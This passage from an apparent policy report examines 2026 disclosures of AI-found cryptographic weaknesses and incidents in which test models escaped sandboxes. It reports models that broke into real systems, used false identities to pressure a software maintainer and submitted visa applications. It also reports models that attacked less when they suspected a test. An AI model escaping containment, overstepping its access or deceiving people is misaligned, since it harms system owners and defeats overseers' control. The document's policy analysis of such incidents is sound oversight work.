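| Wednesday, December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries; eight technology companies backed the NSA's advice |
| Thursday, December 3 | The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and separate from the lattice papers; NIST issued its own statement |
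| Saturday, December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries |

The two companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but did not say which agency they told. It was most likely the NSA, since it led the public warning. Weaker evidence suggests that the NSA was involved well before December. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to that account, which relies on unnamed sources, Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. The NSA may have asked because it already knew of the weaknesses, or as a precaution.

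Some companies also heard before the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote "we were briefed on something" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). NVIDIA similarly gives cloud operators advance notice of flaws in its products. There is a strong case for telling a company like Cloudflare early, because it can move many websites to new encryption at once.

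Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on December 3 that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. It is not clear whether the NCSC knew before the Americans went public. Around midday on December 2, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the NCSC's advice to continue on existing timelines, but that advice concerned the lattice papers. After the NSA's warning, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept the same timelines, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030.

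NIST's role is the hardest to reconstruct. NIST sets the civilian standards but did not join the statement that the NSA issued with CISA and the White House cyber office. A day later, NIST (2026) wrote in its own statement that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks these results are the ones in the published lattice papers. If so, NIST has not publicly shown that it has seen the secret findings, although it did promise to re-examine how long today's encryption will remain adequate. That gap would be strange, because NIST will have to decide when civilian users must retire the affected algorithms.

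CAISI was well placed to hear about the weaknesses early, but neither it nor AISI seems to have had any public role that week.

### The cost of a partial warning

The government told people to hurry without telling them what was broken. Its message was also hard to interpret because, on the same day, the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, while three offices including the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if an attack is difficult today and replacing the encryption takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

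Outsiders tried to work out the rest, and Soghoian collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, compared the methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that a common type of elliptic-curve encryption might be open to attack without a quantum computer. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier relayed a similar claim from a source he considered reliable. Prince advised people to assume that both elliptic-curve encryption and the older RSA method were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the change as a strategic priority, not an emergency. Meanwhile, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

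Naming the algorithms would have let a hospital or bank start with the systems most at risk. Soghoian worries that organisations will instead rush to replace everything, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and take down important systems in the process. But naming the algorithms would also have shown foreign intelligence services where to look for weaknesses, which is a serious risk when the fix takes years. The NSA had already revealed some of this information by listing methods to remove, so the secrecy probably gave less protection than officials hoped, and it still left ordinary users confused.

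The NSA's warning came two days after the lattice papers, and Whitehouse did not say publicly that the two were separate until Thursday. The government and the companies could have avoided part of the confusion by saying so in one sentence on Wednesday.

Because the NSA also breaks codes, Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer. He also doubts that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, an agency that discovered such an attack itself would not have to bring it to the other departments.

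Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. According to Faisal, the proposals would give the NSA a first look at significant findings, require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and limit what commercial users can do with AI models in this area.

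One reason to tell the NSA early is that it knows which classified networks depend on a given algorithm. But if the NSA were told first, with no deadline for telling anyone else, the agency with the strongest interest in secrecy would decide when NIST and the public find out. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies are nevertheless adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

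### When a model under test enters a real system

In the summer of 2026, models began breaking into real systems during tests. In July, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in an August 26 report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This suggests OpenAI had some sign of trouble in time to act.

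Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that testers had told Anthropic's models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

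Developers were not always the first to notice such incidents. Constantin reported that companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If outsiders found some, there may well be others that nobody has found.

These delays are harder to excuse than delays after an ordinary attack. A hospital that discovers a human intruder may need weeks to work out what the intruder did. A developer whose own model broke in should have a detailed log of the model's actions, unless it kept poor records. With that log, the developer can tell the victim which machines the model reached and which passwords it may have seen.

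Suppose a model escapes from a test and enters a clinic's network through an unknown flaw in a commercial mail server. The clinic needs to know within hours so it can check for damage and change its passwords. The mail server's maker needs the technical details to write a patch. A cybersecurity agency can find out whether other organisations are exposed or have seen the same attack. An AI safety institute needs to know how the model got out and why it continued after leaving the test, because other developers may be about to run similar tests. If the developer tells only the institute, the clinic won't know it has a problem, and telling only the clinic leaves the flaw open everywhere else.

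Public accounts of the 2026 incidents mostly describe what the models did, and it is often unclear from them whether a developer contacted a cybersecurity agency before telling the public. CISA's 2025 playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so a company whose own model was the attacker could reasonably be unsure whether the playbook applied.

### AISI's own incident

AISI had a similar incident in July while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model acted against a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI concluded that no harm resulted and published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

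The maintainer needed to know most urgently, because harmful code in a shared project can spread to everyone who installs it. Anthropic needed to know because the same model might do the same elsewhere. The NCSC could have checked whether the project's users were at risk, but no published rule seems to require AISI to tell it.

AISI also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to stop when it reaches a real system. They need to watch the network connection themselves and know in advance whom to notify.

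A government body that tests dangerous models should probably meet a stricter standard than the companies it advises. Three months is reasonable for a careful investigation but far too long for a first notice, which could be a few sentences on what happened, who was affected and whether the danger was over.

### The White House reporting system

The White House task force took up the problem when it began work in October. Stan reported that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action.

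The reporting system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would cover more than Gold Eagle does and would include safeguard bypasses, which the CVE scheme mostly leaves out. At the task force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to Constantin.

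So far there is little to enforce the warning. The leaders have not announced how many hours or days count as a delay, and the executives' accord that the system builds on is, in Trump's words, "morally binding". A company that wants to comply can't tell whether it should report the kind of jailbreak that people post online every week, or only one that unlocks help with a serious attack. If the standard is too broad, the Pentagon will receive thousands of trivial reports. The planners also have to decide whether CISA receives each report at the same time as the Pentagon. CISA already knows many of the companies whose systems a runaway model might enter.

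### State deadlines

State laws do set deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The emergency office also houses California's cybersecurity centre, so reports sent there at least reach the same agency as the people who handle attacks on networks.

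New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape oversight, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that enters a company's network during testing, injures nobody and does not try to deceive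 its developer probably falls outside the definition. The law could therefore have applied to few, if any, of the known break-ins of 2026, even with a shorter reporting deadline.

The high threshold spares the emergency office reports of minor faults. For break-ins, though, it would be simpler and better to ask whether the model gained access to a system without the owner's consent. Developers could usually answer that within a day, and the answer doesn't depend on how much harm followed. The law would also need to require notice to the system's owner, because a report to a state office doesn't protect the owner until somebody passes it on.

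### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission responded to the break-ins as a regulator. By mid-October it had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

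Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate advanced models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers to uncover facts that a company would rather not publish, such as when its staff first noticed an escape. But the process is slow. The Commission was still asking questions months after the first break-ins, and a thief could have used any stolen password long before then.

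Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters had deliberate trials in mind, not a simulation connected to the internet by mistake. The argument is weaker for a model that customers could already use. If the Commission accepts the argument, a developer might have to report it when a released model disrupts a hospital's network, but not when an unreleased model does so during a test.
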